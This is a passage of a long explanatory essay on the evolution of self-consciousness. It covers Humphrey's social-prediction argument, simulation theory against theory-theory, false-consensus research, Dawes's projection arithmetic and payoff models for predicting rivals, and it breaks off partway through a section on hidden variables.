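# Why self-consciousness may have evolved: knowing oneself, predicting others and competing for limited resources

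## What is the argument, and what does it mean by self-consciousness?

Self-consciousness, or self-awareness, is awareness of oneself as oneself, and in particular of one's own mental states. Adult humans have it, but psychologists, biologists and philosophers disagree about which other animals do, and about why any animal should. One answer is that animals aware of their own hunger, fear and preferences can use them as a model of the animals around them, guess what those animals will do next, and so compete better for food, mates and safety. The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey developed this idea in a 1977 lecture and a 1982 magazine article.

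The words "as oneself" matter in the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* gives the example of someone who looks at an old photograph of herself without realising who is in it. She is aware of the person in the photograph but would not say "that's me", so she is not self-conscious in the relevant sense.

### Four capacities that share a name

Writers use "self-consciousness" and related terms for several different capacities, so they can easily argue for one and believe they have explained another. We can imagine a hungry monkey under a fruiting tree, with a larger monkey already in the branches.

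- Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. If the monkey's hunger is unpleasant to it, the monkey is sentient, even if it never registers the fact that it is hungry.
- Awareness of one's own body covers knowing where one's limbs are and sensing signals from inside, such as an empty stomach. Fitch, Allen and Roskies, in *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness*, class the sensing of such signals with seeing and hearing, because its object is a bodily state and not a mental one.
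- Awareness of one's own mental states goes a step up. The monkey registers that it wants the fruit and that it is afraid of the animal above, and it can put that information to use.
- A concept of oneself as one individual among others means that the monkey represents itself as one monkey in a troop, the same sort of creature as the one in the tree.

The evolutionary argument depends on both awareness of one's own mental states and the concept of oneself as one among others. To use its own hunger to predict a rival's behaviour, a monkey must not only feel hunger but recognise it as a state with causes and effects. Otherwise it would have no knowledge to apply to the rival. It must also understand that it and the rival are the same kind of creature, or it would have no reason to apply that knowledge.

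Not everyone defines self-consciousness this way. Fitch and colleagues point out that some researchers treat self-awareness as something quite basic, perhaps the same thing as sentience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* describes a similar view from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that starts from the description of lived experience. On this view, a "pre-reflective" self-consciousness is present whenever anyone is sad, thirsty or in pain, before any introspection (access to one's own mental states that does not depend on watching one's own behaviour). Every sentient animal is then self-conscious by definition, and the evolutionary question becomes the separate question of why sentience evolved.

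### Why the argument can leave feeling aside

The philosopher David Chalmers named the question of why anything is felt at all the "hard problem" of consciousness. Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, thought people neglected a separate question: once something has become conscious, "then what happens?" Fitch and colleagues base their discussion of evolution on Dennett's question because natural selection can act only on what shows up in behaviour.

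The argument about self-consciousness answers a question of Dennett's kind, about what an animal with access to its own hunger can do that an animal without such access cannot. Suppose two monkeys have the same inner monitor, which registers "hungry" under the same conditions and feeds the same predictions about rivals, but only one of the monkeys feels anything. They will make the same predictions and get the same share of the fruit. Whether such a pair could exist is controversial, and Fitch and colleagues are inclined to doubt it. The argument holds either way, because the advantage comes from the information and how the animal uses it.

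Humphrey made nearly the same point, using kettles, in the discussion after his lecture *Nature's Psychologists* (1977). Suppose everybody owns a whistling kettle and it is important to predict when the kettles will whistle. From outside, the facts seem unconnected. A kettle whistles about five minutes after it goes on the stove, sooner if the water was hot, later if someone adds salt, sooner on a mountain top, and never if it is full of treacle. Everyone else's kettle is tin, but yours is glass. You look in and see that the liquid boils just before the whistle. Now the facts make sense, because various things make the liquid boil, and boiling makes the kettle whistle. You can then apply the idea of boiling to all the tin kettles. You would have done just as well if the liquid had turned red instead. The idea helps because some inner state links what happens to the kettle with what the kettle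 does. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable. How it looks from the inside makes no difference to the prediction. Humphrey accepted that this applies to people too. For all he knew, nobody else had ever felt anything like his own hunger, but the concept still helped him understand why they ate.

Yet Humphrey linked feeling to self-awareness. Asked about the distinction in 1977, he separated "raw" consciousness, meaning sensations and desires as they occur, from "reflexive" consciousness, the inward observation of them. But he doubted that the raw kind ever exists alone, and guessed that it evolved to give the reflexive kind something to observe. From this he inferred that animals with no need to understand each other, such as frogs, snails and cod, are probably not conscious at all. This conclusion goes far beyond what the argument requires, because self-awareness could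 have evolved for social prediction even if cod feel pain.

In the same discussion, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran raised another objection. He could see why it helps to be aware of pain, hunger or sexual desire when dealing with others who have them, but not why it helps to be aware of neutral sensations like redness. He said Humphrey had offered "a theory of emotions rather than a theory of consciousness". Humphrey admitted that he had not fully thought the problem through. The objection looks serious for a theory of all consciousness, but it does little to weaken a claim about awareness of one's own wants and fears, since those states determine who fights for the fruit.

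In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Humphrey (2025) now distinguishes more sharply between "cognitive" consciousness, which makes information available across the whole brain, and felt experience. He thinks bees, octopuses and frogs have only the cognitive kind. He still connects feeling to the social argument, and argues that the felt self became our "ticket to having a theory of mind", the ability to attribute wants, feelings and beliefs to others and use these to predict their behaviour.

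### Humphrey's story

The argument grew out of a paper about intelligence, Humphrey's (1976) *The social function of intellect*. Humphrey asked what apes' intelligence is for, because they solve problems in laboratories that they never seem to face in the wild. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they had abundant food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Even the chimpanzees' technique of fishing for termites with a probe spreads by trial and error and by imitation, without much reasoning.

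Humphrey's answer was other apes. A social group shelters the young while they learn, but it also brings together animals with different interests. Food is sometimes scarce and sexual partners often are, so the animals squabble over access. Each animal then has to estimate what the others are likely to do, from evidence that is fleeting, ambiguous and liable to change in response to its own actions. Humphrey compared this to chess. He also described a ratchet in which any heritable gain in outwitting rivals spreads, because the rivals belong to the same breeding population, and the next generation faces cleverer rivals. In a postscript he credited Alison Jolly's 1966 paper on lemurs with anticipating several of these points. The 1976 argument does not yet include a function for self-consciousness.

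Humphrey took that step in the 1977 lecture, where he argued that a clever animal also needs the right concepts for thinking about behaviour. His example was the behaviourists, psychologists who refused to discuss inner states and studied only stimuli and responses. Although they had experiments, statistics and libraries, he thought a rat that knew only what they had found out about rats would bungle every encounter with another rat. This is a jibe rather than a measurement, but it shows that he believed the difficulty lay in having the right concepts.

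Humphrey's *Consciousness* (1982), subtitled "a just-so story" after Kipling's fables of how animals got their features, turned the idea into a narrative about ancestors with clever brains and "blank minds". They acted hungry when they lacked food and fearful when they were in danger, but had no access to any inner reason for what they did. This was no great handicap for their way of life, and they could even explain behaviour to some extent by watching it from outside. If asked why he was looking in the larder, an unconscious Humphrey could not have said that he felt hungry, but he could have said that it was five hours since Humphrey last ate, or that Humphrey tends to fidget less after a snack.

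In Humphrey's account, social life then became harder. By three or four million years ago, and possibly much earlier, human ancestors had left the forest to hunt and gather on the African savanna. They now depended on cooperation, on sharing and borrowing, and on a long childhood spent learning from others. But each individual still favoured itself, its kin and its friends, and a society that relied on trust gave it new opportunities to manoeuvre for advantage. Humphrey argues that those who understood their companions best left the most descendants.

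Humphrey imagined two kinds of player in this setting. The behaviourist starts with a blank slate. He collects evidence about what happens to himself and others, correlates stimuli with responses, tries to infer what lies between them, and gradually finds patterns. This report calls him a behaviour-reader because he predicts others from observable cues and learned regularities, without attributing mental states. The introspectionist already knows part of the pattern from his own experience. Since childhood he has felt that going without food makes him hungry and that hunger makes him go to the larder, and he assumes the same is true of everyone else. Humphrey compares him to someone who has seen the fire in his own hearth send smoke up his chimney, and so cannot help supposing a fire when he sees smoke from the house across the road. Thomas Hobbes had made the same argument in *Leviathan*,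 writing that because people's thoughts and passions are alike, whoever looks into himself can read what others think and feel on similar occasions. In Humphrey's account, a few introspectionists appeared among the behaviourists and outplayed them, so natural selection favoured introspection.

Humphrey wrote that the behaviourist's method must have served for many millions of years and probably still serves most social animals today. In his story, the behaviourist loses to a rival who does the same job faster. The argument therefore depends on relative efficiency, and Humphrey does not say how complicated social life has to become before reading others from outside stops being good enough. This may be why he has given different answers about which animals are conscious. In 1977 he thought wolves, chimpanzees and elephants were probably conscious. In 1982 he was not convinced that any other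 species had taken the same path as ours, and left the social carnivores and great apes undecided. By 2025 he was crediting mammals and birds in general with felt experience and a sense of self.

### The argument in six steps

Without the savanna and the larder, the argument runs like this:

1. How much of a scarce resource an animal gets depends on what other animals do.
2. What they do depends on hidden states: their needs, their emotions and what they value.
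3. An animal that tracks those states predicts others better, for the cost, than an animal that tracks behaviour alone.
4. Awareness of one's own states supplies a model of theirs.
5. Better prediction raises an animal's chances of surviving and breeding, and saves it exploration.
6. So natural selection favoured self-consciousness.

The idea of scarcity comes from the 1976 paper, and the ideas of hidden states and an inner model come from the 1977 and 1982 works. The claim that the model saves exploration builds on an idea from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, which Humphrey quoted at the start of his lecture. Craik's idea was that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can react to situations before they arise and try out alternatives without risking injury.

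Few people would dispute that others' behaviour affects an animal's share of resources, at least in social species, although food is not always what runs short, as with Humphrey's gorillas. The claim about hidden states is also fairly safe, but knowing about an inner state adds little if an outward cue tracks it closely, as "five hours since the last meal" tracks hunger.

Thinking in terms of hunger is useful because many circumstances lead to it and many actions follow from it. If there are five circumstances and six actions, an animal that doesn't track hidden states such as hunger may have to learn thirty separate links between them. An animal that links each circumstance and each action to hunger needs only eleven. With one circumstance and one action, including hunger means learning two links instead of one. So whether tracking hidden states helps depends on how varied the situations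 are and how little time the animal has to learn.

Even where a middle term is useful, the animal need not find it by introspection. An experimental psychologist can infer "hunger" from data. Humphrey also considered whether social animals are born with the concepts they need, much as the linguist Noam Chomsky held that children are born with a knowledge of grammar. He found introspection "more attractive" because it gives the animal its variables without an enormous survey of behaviour, and because it includes states such as awe, guilt and jealousy that a survey might never reveal. That is a reason to expect introspection to take little effort, but it does not rule out inborn concepts, which might take even less. Projection also works only as far as the other animal resembles oneself, and Humphrey assumed this resemblance by supposing that the introspectionist is not untypical.

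### Adaptation, by-product, reuse

Even if the first five steps are all true, the sixth doesn't follow, because a trait can be useful today without having evolved for that use. In *Consciousness at sea*, Mikhalevich (2025) uses terms from evolutionary biology to set out the possibilities for consciousness in general. An adaptation is a trait that spread because of what it did for its bearers. A by-product exists because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. An exaptation is a trait that later took on a new use. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they served for flight. A frozen accident neither serves a function nor accompanies a trait that does.

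A trait's present use may not be the reason it first evolved. As Fitch and colleagues recount, fossils of feathered dinosaurs show that feathers are older than powered flight, and ostriches still have feathers although they no longer fly. Self-consciousness might have a similar history. It might be a by-product of an ability to read others that animals later applied to themselves, or it might have evolved for some other purpose, such as controlling one's own thinking, and become socially useful later.

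In a thought experiment, Mikhalevich imagines that a quirk of development made every feather on Earth blue. Blueness would then always accompany flight, but birds would fly just as well if their feathers were another colour, so blueness is no part of what makes a wing work. Similarly, finding self-awareness in every animal that is good at predicting others would not show that self-awareness helps them do so. We would also need to know whether they would predict less well without it.

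Humphrey had proposed something close to that test. He had worked for years with Helen, a rhesus monkey who had lost almost all of her visual cortex to surgery. She learned to run around a furnished room and pick currants off the floor, but he suspected that she had no sensation of seeing, a condition known in human patients as blindsight. In the 1977 lecture he predicted that a monkey who had the operation soon after birth would find its way about normally and yet be "blind to the idea that another monkey can see". This prediction could be tested without fossil evidence, but a positive result would show only what self-knowledge does in a living animal, and a trait's current use may have played no part in its spread.

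Comparing species is the main way to investigate why self-awareness evolved. If social prediction drove its evolution, self-awareness should appear independently in unrelated lineages that face intense competition from their own species, and dwindle where that competition stops. Humphrey makes a similar prediction about octopuses: if one were engineered to have a felt self, the new genes would soon disappear because an octopus has no use for them. If self-awareness is a by-product of another trait, it should appear wherever that trait does, with or without such competition. And if self-awareness gained its social use only later, it should have evolved before complex social life.

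All of this presupposes a way of telling which animals are self-aware. Mikhalevich describes this problem as circular, because knowing what consciousness is for would tell us which lineages to look for it in, but we need data from many lineages to work out what it is for. Humphrey met the same difficulty with intelligence in 1976. He conceded that wolves seemed less intelligent than their social lives would suggest, and orang-utans more intelligent, and that there were no agreed measures of intelligence or sociality.

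A shortcut is to argue that self-awareness is probably an adaptation if it is complex and biologically demanding, because such traits seldom persist unless they are useful. Humphrey's 2025 paper starts from a related assumption, that a faculty as surprising as felt experience can hardly be a mere by-product of brain complexity. Mikhalevich accepts the general principle but replies that there is as yet no independent evidence that consciousness is either complex or demanding, and the same seems true of self-consciousness. A weak case for adaptation does not show that self-awareness is a by-product. Anyone who proposes that it is one has to name the trait that selection did favour and show how its development also produces self-awareness.

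## How could knowing your own mind help you predict someone else?

The fourth step of the argument is that awareness of your own states gives you a model of other individuals' states. Philosophers of mind have developed a similar idea, called simulation, in which you predict what someone will do by running your own decision processes on that person's situation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed it in 1986, and Alvin Goldman did much to make it prominent. Their opponents think people predict each other using knowledge about how minds work. If the opponents are right, an animal could be very good at predicting its rivals without knowing much about itself.

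### Simulation, step by step

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) uses the example of a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move. By simulation, she would go about it like this:

1. She takes her opponent's situation, imagining that she has the black pieces and wants Black to win.
2. She runs her own decision process on it. This is the process she uses for her own moves, but she runs it "off-line", so it yields a pretend decision and her hand stays where it is.
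3. She corrects for known differences. If her opponent hates to give up a queen, she tries to decide as someone who hates to give up a queen.
4. She reads off the prediction, and expects her opponent to make the move she has just pretended to choose.

She can often skip the third step. Simulation theorists think that by default people make no adjustment and credit others with states just like their own. This works well enough between individuals who are competing or cooperating in nearly the same situation, such as two hungry monkeys under one tree. When she does adjust, she has to keep her own beliefs and preferences out of the pretend decision, which takes effort. Simulation theorists therefore expect people to make what psychologists call egocentric errors, in which they assume others are more like themselves than they really are.

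Simulation is appealing because it takes few extra resources. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. You can work it out from aerodynamic theory, or you can build a model and test it. To predict other people, you don't have to build a model, because your own mind can serve as one. A monkey that makes its own decisions about fruit every day is in the same position.

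Dennett doubted that simulation is really a separate method. He wrote that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what came to mind would depend on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why imagining another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that other people, unlike bridges, are similar to us, so we can reuse our own mental processes to simulate theirs without knowing how those processes work. The philosopher Frank Jackson then argued that a simulator must at least assume that other people are similar, which is already a bit of theory. One answer is that the similarity has to exist, but the simulator doesn't have to know about it, just as salt dissolves in water without any knowledge of chemistry. If that is right, an animal only has to be similar to others of its kind, and the evolutionary argument is wrong to require that it also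 think of itself as one of them.

### Prediction from a theory

The rival account, called the theory-theory, holds that people have a set of rules about minds, mostly without being able to state them. One rule is that someone who wants something, and believes a certain action will get it, will normally take that action. Some theorists think children work out these rules by testing hypotheses, as a scientist would, and others think the core rules are inborn. Either way, this is more than behaviour-reading, because the rules refer to wants and beliefs.

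Saxe's *Against simulation* (2005) used the mistakes people make to argue for the theory-theory. Careless tests of a scale model give errors that scatter around the right answer, whereas relying on a wrong theory gives errors that all go in the same direction. In an experiment by the psychologist Ted Ruffman, a four-year-old and an adult sat in front of a dish of red and green beads and a dish of yellow ones. Both watched someone move a bead, under cover, from the red-and-green dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, the children overwhelmingly said red. Children who successfully simulated the adult would have said that the adult didn't know, and those who failed to set aside their own knowledge would have said green. "Red" makes sense if the children were following a rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

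Adults also make mistakes in a consistent direction when they predict others. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how they thought their spouse would answer. Both partners took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but each expected the other to take more responsibility for the good events than for the bad. If they had used their own answers as a model, they would have expected their spouse to be just as even-handed.

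Saxe accepts that simulation can easily explain one common error, the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that others know what they know. She favours a mixed account, in which people use a theory of mind to set up the simulation and correct it. Many philosophers now agree that people use both methods, but disagree about how much each contributes.

Saxe's evidence is mostly about beliefs and reasoning, which matters for the evolutionary argument. She notes that brain regions which respond to stories about a character's beliefs do not respond to stories about hunger, thirst or tiredness, and that even two-year-olds reason accurately about desires that differ from their own. She also allows that some kind of mirroring may help with simple emotions such as fear. A squabble over fruit depends mainly on hunger and fear, so her case against simulation is weakest where Humphrey most needs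 simulation to work. This doesn't show that people simulate hunger, since even toddlers might have a good theory of it.

### Where introspection comes in

Suppose simulation does happen. It could still be of no use to the evolutionary argument, because simulation theorists disagree about whether it requires self-awareness.

Goldman thinks introspection can help us recognise what someone else feels. On his account, Lisa sees John's disgusted face, which sets off something like disgust in her. She then introspects that state, recognises it as disgust, and judges that John is disgusted. The middle stage is introspection in the full sense, an inner process that detects and classifies the state, and Lisa can't reach the final judgement without it.

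Gordon thinks you can understand someone else's mind without looking inward at your own. In his view, when you imagine being John in John's situation, you already represent his state of mind, with no further judgement. Even saying what someone believes does not require looking inward. Suppose Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. To find out whether Tom believes that Fido enjoys watching television, you take up Tom's point of view and ask whether Fido enjoys watching television. That question is about the dog, so you can answer it without inspecting any beliefs.

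Peter Carruthers, a critic of both, objects that Gordon's method suits beliefs but is hard to extend to goals, intentions and fears. A monkey can't discover that it is afraid just by checking a fact about the tree, for example. This limitation matters here because goals, intentions and fears determine who gets the fruit.

Introspection may be most useful in the correcting step. Suppose a monkey has just eaten and its rival has not. If the monkey runs its own decision process unchanged, it will wrongly predict that the rival will leave the fruit alone. To predict correctly, it has to run the process as though it were hungry, so it has to pick out hunger from everything else going on inside it. It seems hard to do this on purpose without registering hunger as a state of its own. But the monkey might not need to do it on purpose, because the sight of a rival searching frantically for food could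 automatically stir up a faint hunger, much as John's face stirred up disgust in Lisa.

Heal's version suggests another use for self-knowledge. She limits simulation to thinking that makes rational sense. If you want sushi and believe that a phone call will get you some, I can simulate your decision to call. If you have taken a drug, I can't simulate its effects and need to know what it does. By that standard, you can use simulation to predict that a hungry person will go to the larder, but not that someone who has missed meals will be hungry. You have to know already that missing meals causes hunger. Humphrey's introspectionist knows this from having felt it. In effect, he has learned part of a theory from his own experience, and he may rely on that theory as much as on simulation.

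### Needs, emotions and values

The argument lumps together several kinds of hidden state, and self-knowledge does not help equally with all of them.

O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012), in *More Than Skin Deep*, found that people given salty snacks without water overestimated how much thirst bothered others. People who were outdoors in winter made the same mistake about cold. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that thirsty people overestimated others' thirst more when they had not been able to drink. The thirsty people went wrong by using their own thirst to judge whether someone else was thirsty at the moment. Your own thirst is still a good guide to what a thirsty person will do, because thirst works in much the same way in everyone.

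With emotions, the other individual's face may supply what is missing. The evidence is best for disgust. The neuroscientist Bruno Wicker and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched films of disgusted faces and later while they inhaled foul smells. The same area, the left anterior insula, responded both times. People with Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it on faces. They see well enough and know enough about disgust to do the task, and they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues. People seem to read disgusted faces partly through their own disgust, but they have other ways to work out that someone is disgusted.

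Values are harder to predict this way, because people differ in them for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of predicting how an acquaintance will vote. If you imagine yourself in the polling booth, candidate A is the obvious choice. Then you remember things the acquaintance has said, or how he dresses and what he eats, and you have to imagine a different sort of person in the booth, who might well choose candidate B. Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, found that people often don't adjust enough. Even when they could earn money for good answers, participants overestimated how common their own political stance, level of happiness and brand of mobile phone were.

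### What your own choice is worth as evidence

You can also take your own choices or states as evidence about what others will choose or feel, without re-enacting their decisions. This is called social projection, and its value is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose that a share p of a population prefers red berries and the rest prefer black ones. You know nothing about p, so you treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. You are a random member of the population, and you have to predict which color another random member will choose.

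With no data you can only guess, and you will be right 50% of the time.

Suppose you know your own choice and predict that the other person will make the same one. You are right if you both prefer red, which has probability p², or if you both prefer black, which has probability (1 − p)². Each probability averages 1/3 over all values of p, so you are right 2/3 of the time, or about 67%.

At the other extreme, you might have seen so many choices that you know p exactly. Then you predict whatever the majority prefers, and you are right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. That averages 75%, and you can't do better because some individuals differ from the majority.

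For the cases in between, Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, use a simple rule from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. If k of the n choices you know about were red, the probability that the next one is red is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With three known choices, the number of reds is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. So half the time all three agree, and you predict correctly with probability 4/5. The other half of the time they split two to one, and the probability is 3/5. The average is 70%. With two known choices, you predict correctly with probability 3/4 when they agree, which happens two-thirds of the time, and 1/2 when they disagree. The average is 2/3, the same as with one known choice.

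| Choices you know, including your own | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 20 | 74% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

Your own choice therefore gives you two-thirds of the possible gain, which is why self-knowledge could matter to an animal that has seen little of its rivals.

Dawes used this reasoning in 1989 to defend people accused of irrationality. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, had asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed gave higher estimates of how many other students would agree than students who refused. At least one group had to be wrong, and the researchers attributed the gap to bias. Dawes replied that each student had one piece of evidence, their own decision, and that students with different evidence should give different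 estimates. Dawes (1999) complained that inferring how common something is from a single case gets called "false consensus" when that case is oneself.

In this calculation, the first choice you learn about improves your predictions most, whether it is yours or a stranger's. Your own choice is special only because you always know it. Once you have seen 20 other people choose, adding your own raises your accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

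The 67% accuracy also depends on your knowing nothing about the population beforehand. If you already know that between 40% and 60% prefer red, your own choice raises your accuracy only from 50% to 50.7%. A monkey that has spent ten years in the same troop knows a lot about which foods the others like, so projection should help it most with newcomers and unfamiliar situations.

### Would a record of your own choices do just as well?

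The calculation doesn't require introspection. You need to know that you chose the red berries, which you could learn by watching your own hand. One of Humphrey's "blank minds" would also score 67% if it remembered what it had eaten. The social psychologist Daryl Bem made a similar point in the late 1960s. As Saxe recounts, Bem noticed that people explaining their own actions often made the same errors as observers who had only read about those actions, and he concluded that there was no need to credit people with "a font of private knowledge" about themselves.

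Knowing your own mind could help you predict someone else in a new situation, where you have no record of how they behaved before. Suppose a drought has left a single waterhole with a leopard nearby, and neither of two monkeys has faced anything like it. A monkey that can tell its thirst is stronger than its fear has some evidence about what the other will do before either has moved.

People do seem to project onto others even choices that they have not yet made. Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to students and asked them to estimate how many people had agreed to wear the sign. Half of the students said what they themselves would have done before giving their estimates, and the other half said so only afterwards. Their own preference affected their estimates to the same extent in both groups. But this doesn't show that they introspected, because they may simply have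 run the decision off-line and used the answer, as Gordon would expect.

The reply is stronger when the two animals are in different states. Suppose that hungry monkeys fight for fruit and well-fed ones don't, and that each monkey is hungry half the time, independently of the others. You then can't predict your rival's behavior from your own last choice, and you are back to being right 50% of the time. But suppose you can judge whether the rival is hungry from how long it has gone without food, and your judgment is right 80% of the time. If you also know that hunger leads to fighting, you will predict the rival's behavior correctly 80% of the time. You can't learn the link between hunger and fighting from a list of your past choices alone, because the list leaves out the state you were in when you made them.

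A behaviour-reader could add to the list by noting how long it had gone without food each time it fought, and apply the pattern to its rival. This would work until hunger had a cause not on the list, such as a recent illness. An animal that keeps track of hunger itself would cope with the new case.

So the reply refutes the claim that knowing your own choices is enough, but it doesn't show that the animal must introspect. The animal might have been born with the concept of hunger, a possibility Humphrey considered.

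### People learning each other's tastes

*Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* (Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) measured how people's own tastes affect the way they learn someone else's. Hungry participants bid for snacks and chose between pairs of them. Each of 31 participants then tried to learn which snack an earlier participant, called their "partner", had chosen from each of 20 pairs. They saw every pair 30 times, 600 trials in all, and earned a penny for each correct answer. After each answer, a box appeared around one of the snacks to show the partner's choice, but it was correct only 80% of the time.

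Participants made more errors on pairs where their partner's taste differed from their own. This gap was widest at the start, but it lasted through the final ten rounds, when participants had stopped improving.

The researchers fitted several mathematical models to the answers and response times to find out how participants' own tastes influenced their decisions. In the best model, a participant's own taste acted as a prior, the belief you begin with and then revise as evidence comes in. It also gave each decision a slight head start towards the snack they preferred, however much evidence had built up.

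The researchers tested whether this helped by simulating the task with learners who used their own tastes in these ways and learners who ignored them. Using one's own taste as a prior improved accuracy by up to 7.2 percentage points on the first trial, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the time learning levelled off. The best combination of prior and head start improved accuracy by only about 0.7 points over the whole task. With feedback that was right only 60% of the time, people's actual habits would have gained them 1.8 points. Much as in the calculation with the berries, self-knowledge helped somewhat when there was little other evidence, and hardly at all after that.

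Another result is harder to reconcile with the evolutionary argument. The researchers gave the same task to 30 other people but told them only to learn which snack in each pair was "correct", with no mention of a partner. Their own tastes influenced their answers in much the same way, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on thinking about another mind. People may tend to pick the snack they like, whatever the question.

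The people who knew they had a partner did better in one respect, getting more of the first trials right before they had seen any feedback. They seem to have done this by considering which snacks are popular. On average about 70% of participants preferred the more popular snack in a pair, while a participant's own taste matched the partner's on only about 62% of the trials where a comparison was possible. Knowing that their partner was a person probably helped because they could use what they knew about people in general, which is closer to using a theory than to introspection.

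### When people trust themselves too much

Under Dawes's calculation, people should rely less on their own choices as they learn more about others. Krueger and Clement ran three experiments to test whether people do this.

In the first study, 122 students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and then estimated how many people would agree with each. For all 40 statements, those who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. Warning the students about this bias did not significantly change it, and neither did showing them the true percentage after every estimate or doing both.

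Yet projection helped the students, accounting for what little they got right about the order of popularity. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true percentages, where 1 is perfect, and this fell to 0.01 when the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

The second experiment compared the influence of a person's own answer with that of someone else's. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and learned how another person, supposedly picked at random, had responded. The two answers should count equally, but the student's own answer shifted the final estimate by 21 percentage points and the other person's by less than 10.

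The third study used the sandwich board again, with 222 students. Before learning anything about others, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not. They then learned that one person had agreed, then three, and finally twenty out of twenty. The gap was still about 15 points. The researchers calculated that one person's choice should make a difference of only about 4.5 points by then.

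Another 97 students did the same exercise with chips drawn from an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue. After one blue chip, the best estimate is 67% blue, but three-quarters of them stayed at 50%. Hearing about one other person who agreed to wear the sign also had no significant effect on estimates. People seem to ignore a first observation, the most valuable one they will get, unless it is about themselves. An egocentric habit could therefore have been useful to creatures who reason this way, even though it misleads them later.

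### When the other is not like you

Projection depends on other people being similar to you, and you can easily be wrong about how similar they are. If 70% of a population prefers red, members of the majority who project will be right 70% of the time, and members of the minority only 30%, which is worse than tossing a coin. People don't seem to know which group they are in. In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, students with unusual answers projected just as strongly as students with typical ones. When Tarantola and colleagues ran simulations with random tastes, so that learners' preferences were unrelated to their partners', learners who relied on their own preferences did worse than those who didn't.

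Two people may also differ because they understand the same choice differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the more room a question leaves for interpretation, the more people overestimate how much others agree with them. They forget that others may interpret the question differently. In terms of simulation, they imagine themselves in the other person's place but keep their own interpretation of the question.

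People project less onto those who seem different, which is a rough safeguard against misjudging them. The Jury Expert's *Polar Opposites* (2012) describes a study by the psychologist Daniel Ames in which students projected their own preferences, such as a desire for body piercings, onto students at their own university but not onto those at others. But people can also project less because of a difference that is irrelevant, as politics is to how cold someone gets. In O'Brien and Ellsworth's experiments, participants read about a hiker lost in winter without food, water or extra clothes. According to The Atlantic's *Study of the Day*, the hiker was either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a Republican who supported traditional marriage. When the hiker's politics were opposed to their own, participants' cold or thirst no longer affected their judgement of how the hiker felt.

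Among animals competing for food, differences in size and rank are more likely to matter. A small monkey and a large one may be equally hungry, but only the small one has much reason to be afraid. If the small monkey assumes the large one shares both its hunger and its fear, it will be right about the hunger but wrong about the fear, and it will expect the large monkey to back down.

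## Does predicting rivals' minds pay when resources are limited?

A small monkey that wrongly expects a large one to back down may get bitten as well as lose the fruit. Even correct predictions take time and energy. So the evolutionary argument holds only if self-knowledge improves predictions enough to justify that time and energy.

When food, mates or territory run short, animals gain more from predicting what their rivals will do. But they also have limited energy, memory and time, which limits how much they can model their rivals.

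Suppose a fruit gives a monkey 10 units of energy. If the monkey challenges a well-fed rival, the rival leaves and the monkey gets the fruit. If it challenges a hungry rival, they fight and the monkey loses 10 units. Rivals are hungry half the time, so a monkey that can't tell which ones are hungry gains nothing on average by challenging them. A monkey that can always tell will challenge only well-fed rivals and gain an average of 5 units per encounter. If its judgement is right 80% of the time, it gains 3 units, and at 60% it gains 1. If modelling the rival's mind uses 2 units per encounter, the monkey still gains 1 unit at 80% accuracy but loses 1 at 60%.

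If another tree nearby is also fruiting, winning this fruit might be worth only 1 unit. A monkey relying on the 80% judgement would then lose 0.6 units per encounter, because it loses more in an occasional fight than the fruit is worth, so it does better to walk away every time. The 80% judgement is also useless if the fruit is worth 10 units but nine in ten rivals are hungry. Predicting rivals therefore helps when a lot is at stake and rivals vary in how hungry they are.

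### How a hidden variable saves effort

The psychologist Andrew Whiten argued that tracking hidden states can make prediction easier. In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?* (1996), he pointed out that an animal can observe only behaviour and its surroundings, so mindreading has to be a special way of analysing behaviour. In his account, an animal does this by using an intervening variable, much as Humphrey used boiling to explain the kettles.

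*Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) illustrates the idea with a psychologist studying thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and salt-water injections all affect how fast an animal presses a lever for fluid, how much it drinks and how much bitter quinine it will tolerate. The psychologist can explain all of this by linking each cause and each effect to thirst.

A hidden variable reduces the number of links here, as it did in the earlier example, where eleven links through hunger replaced thirty direct ones. Connecting *m* cues to *n* behaviours takes *m* × *n* direct links but only *m* + *n* through a hidden variable. With six of each, that means 12 links instead of 36.

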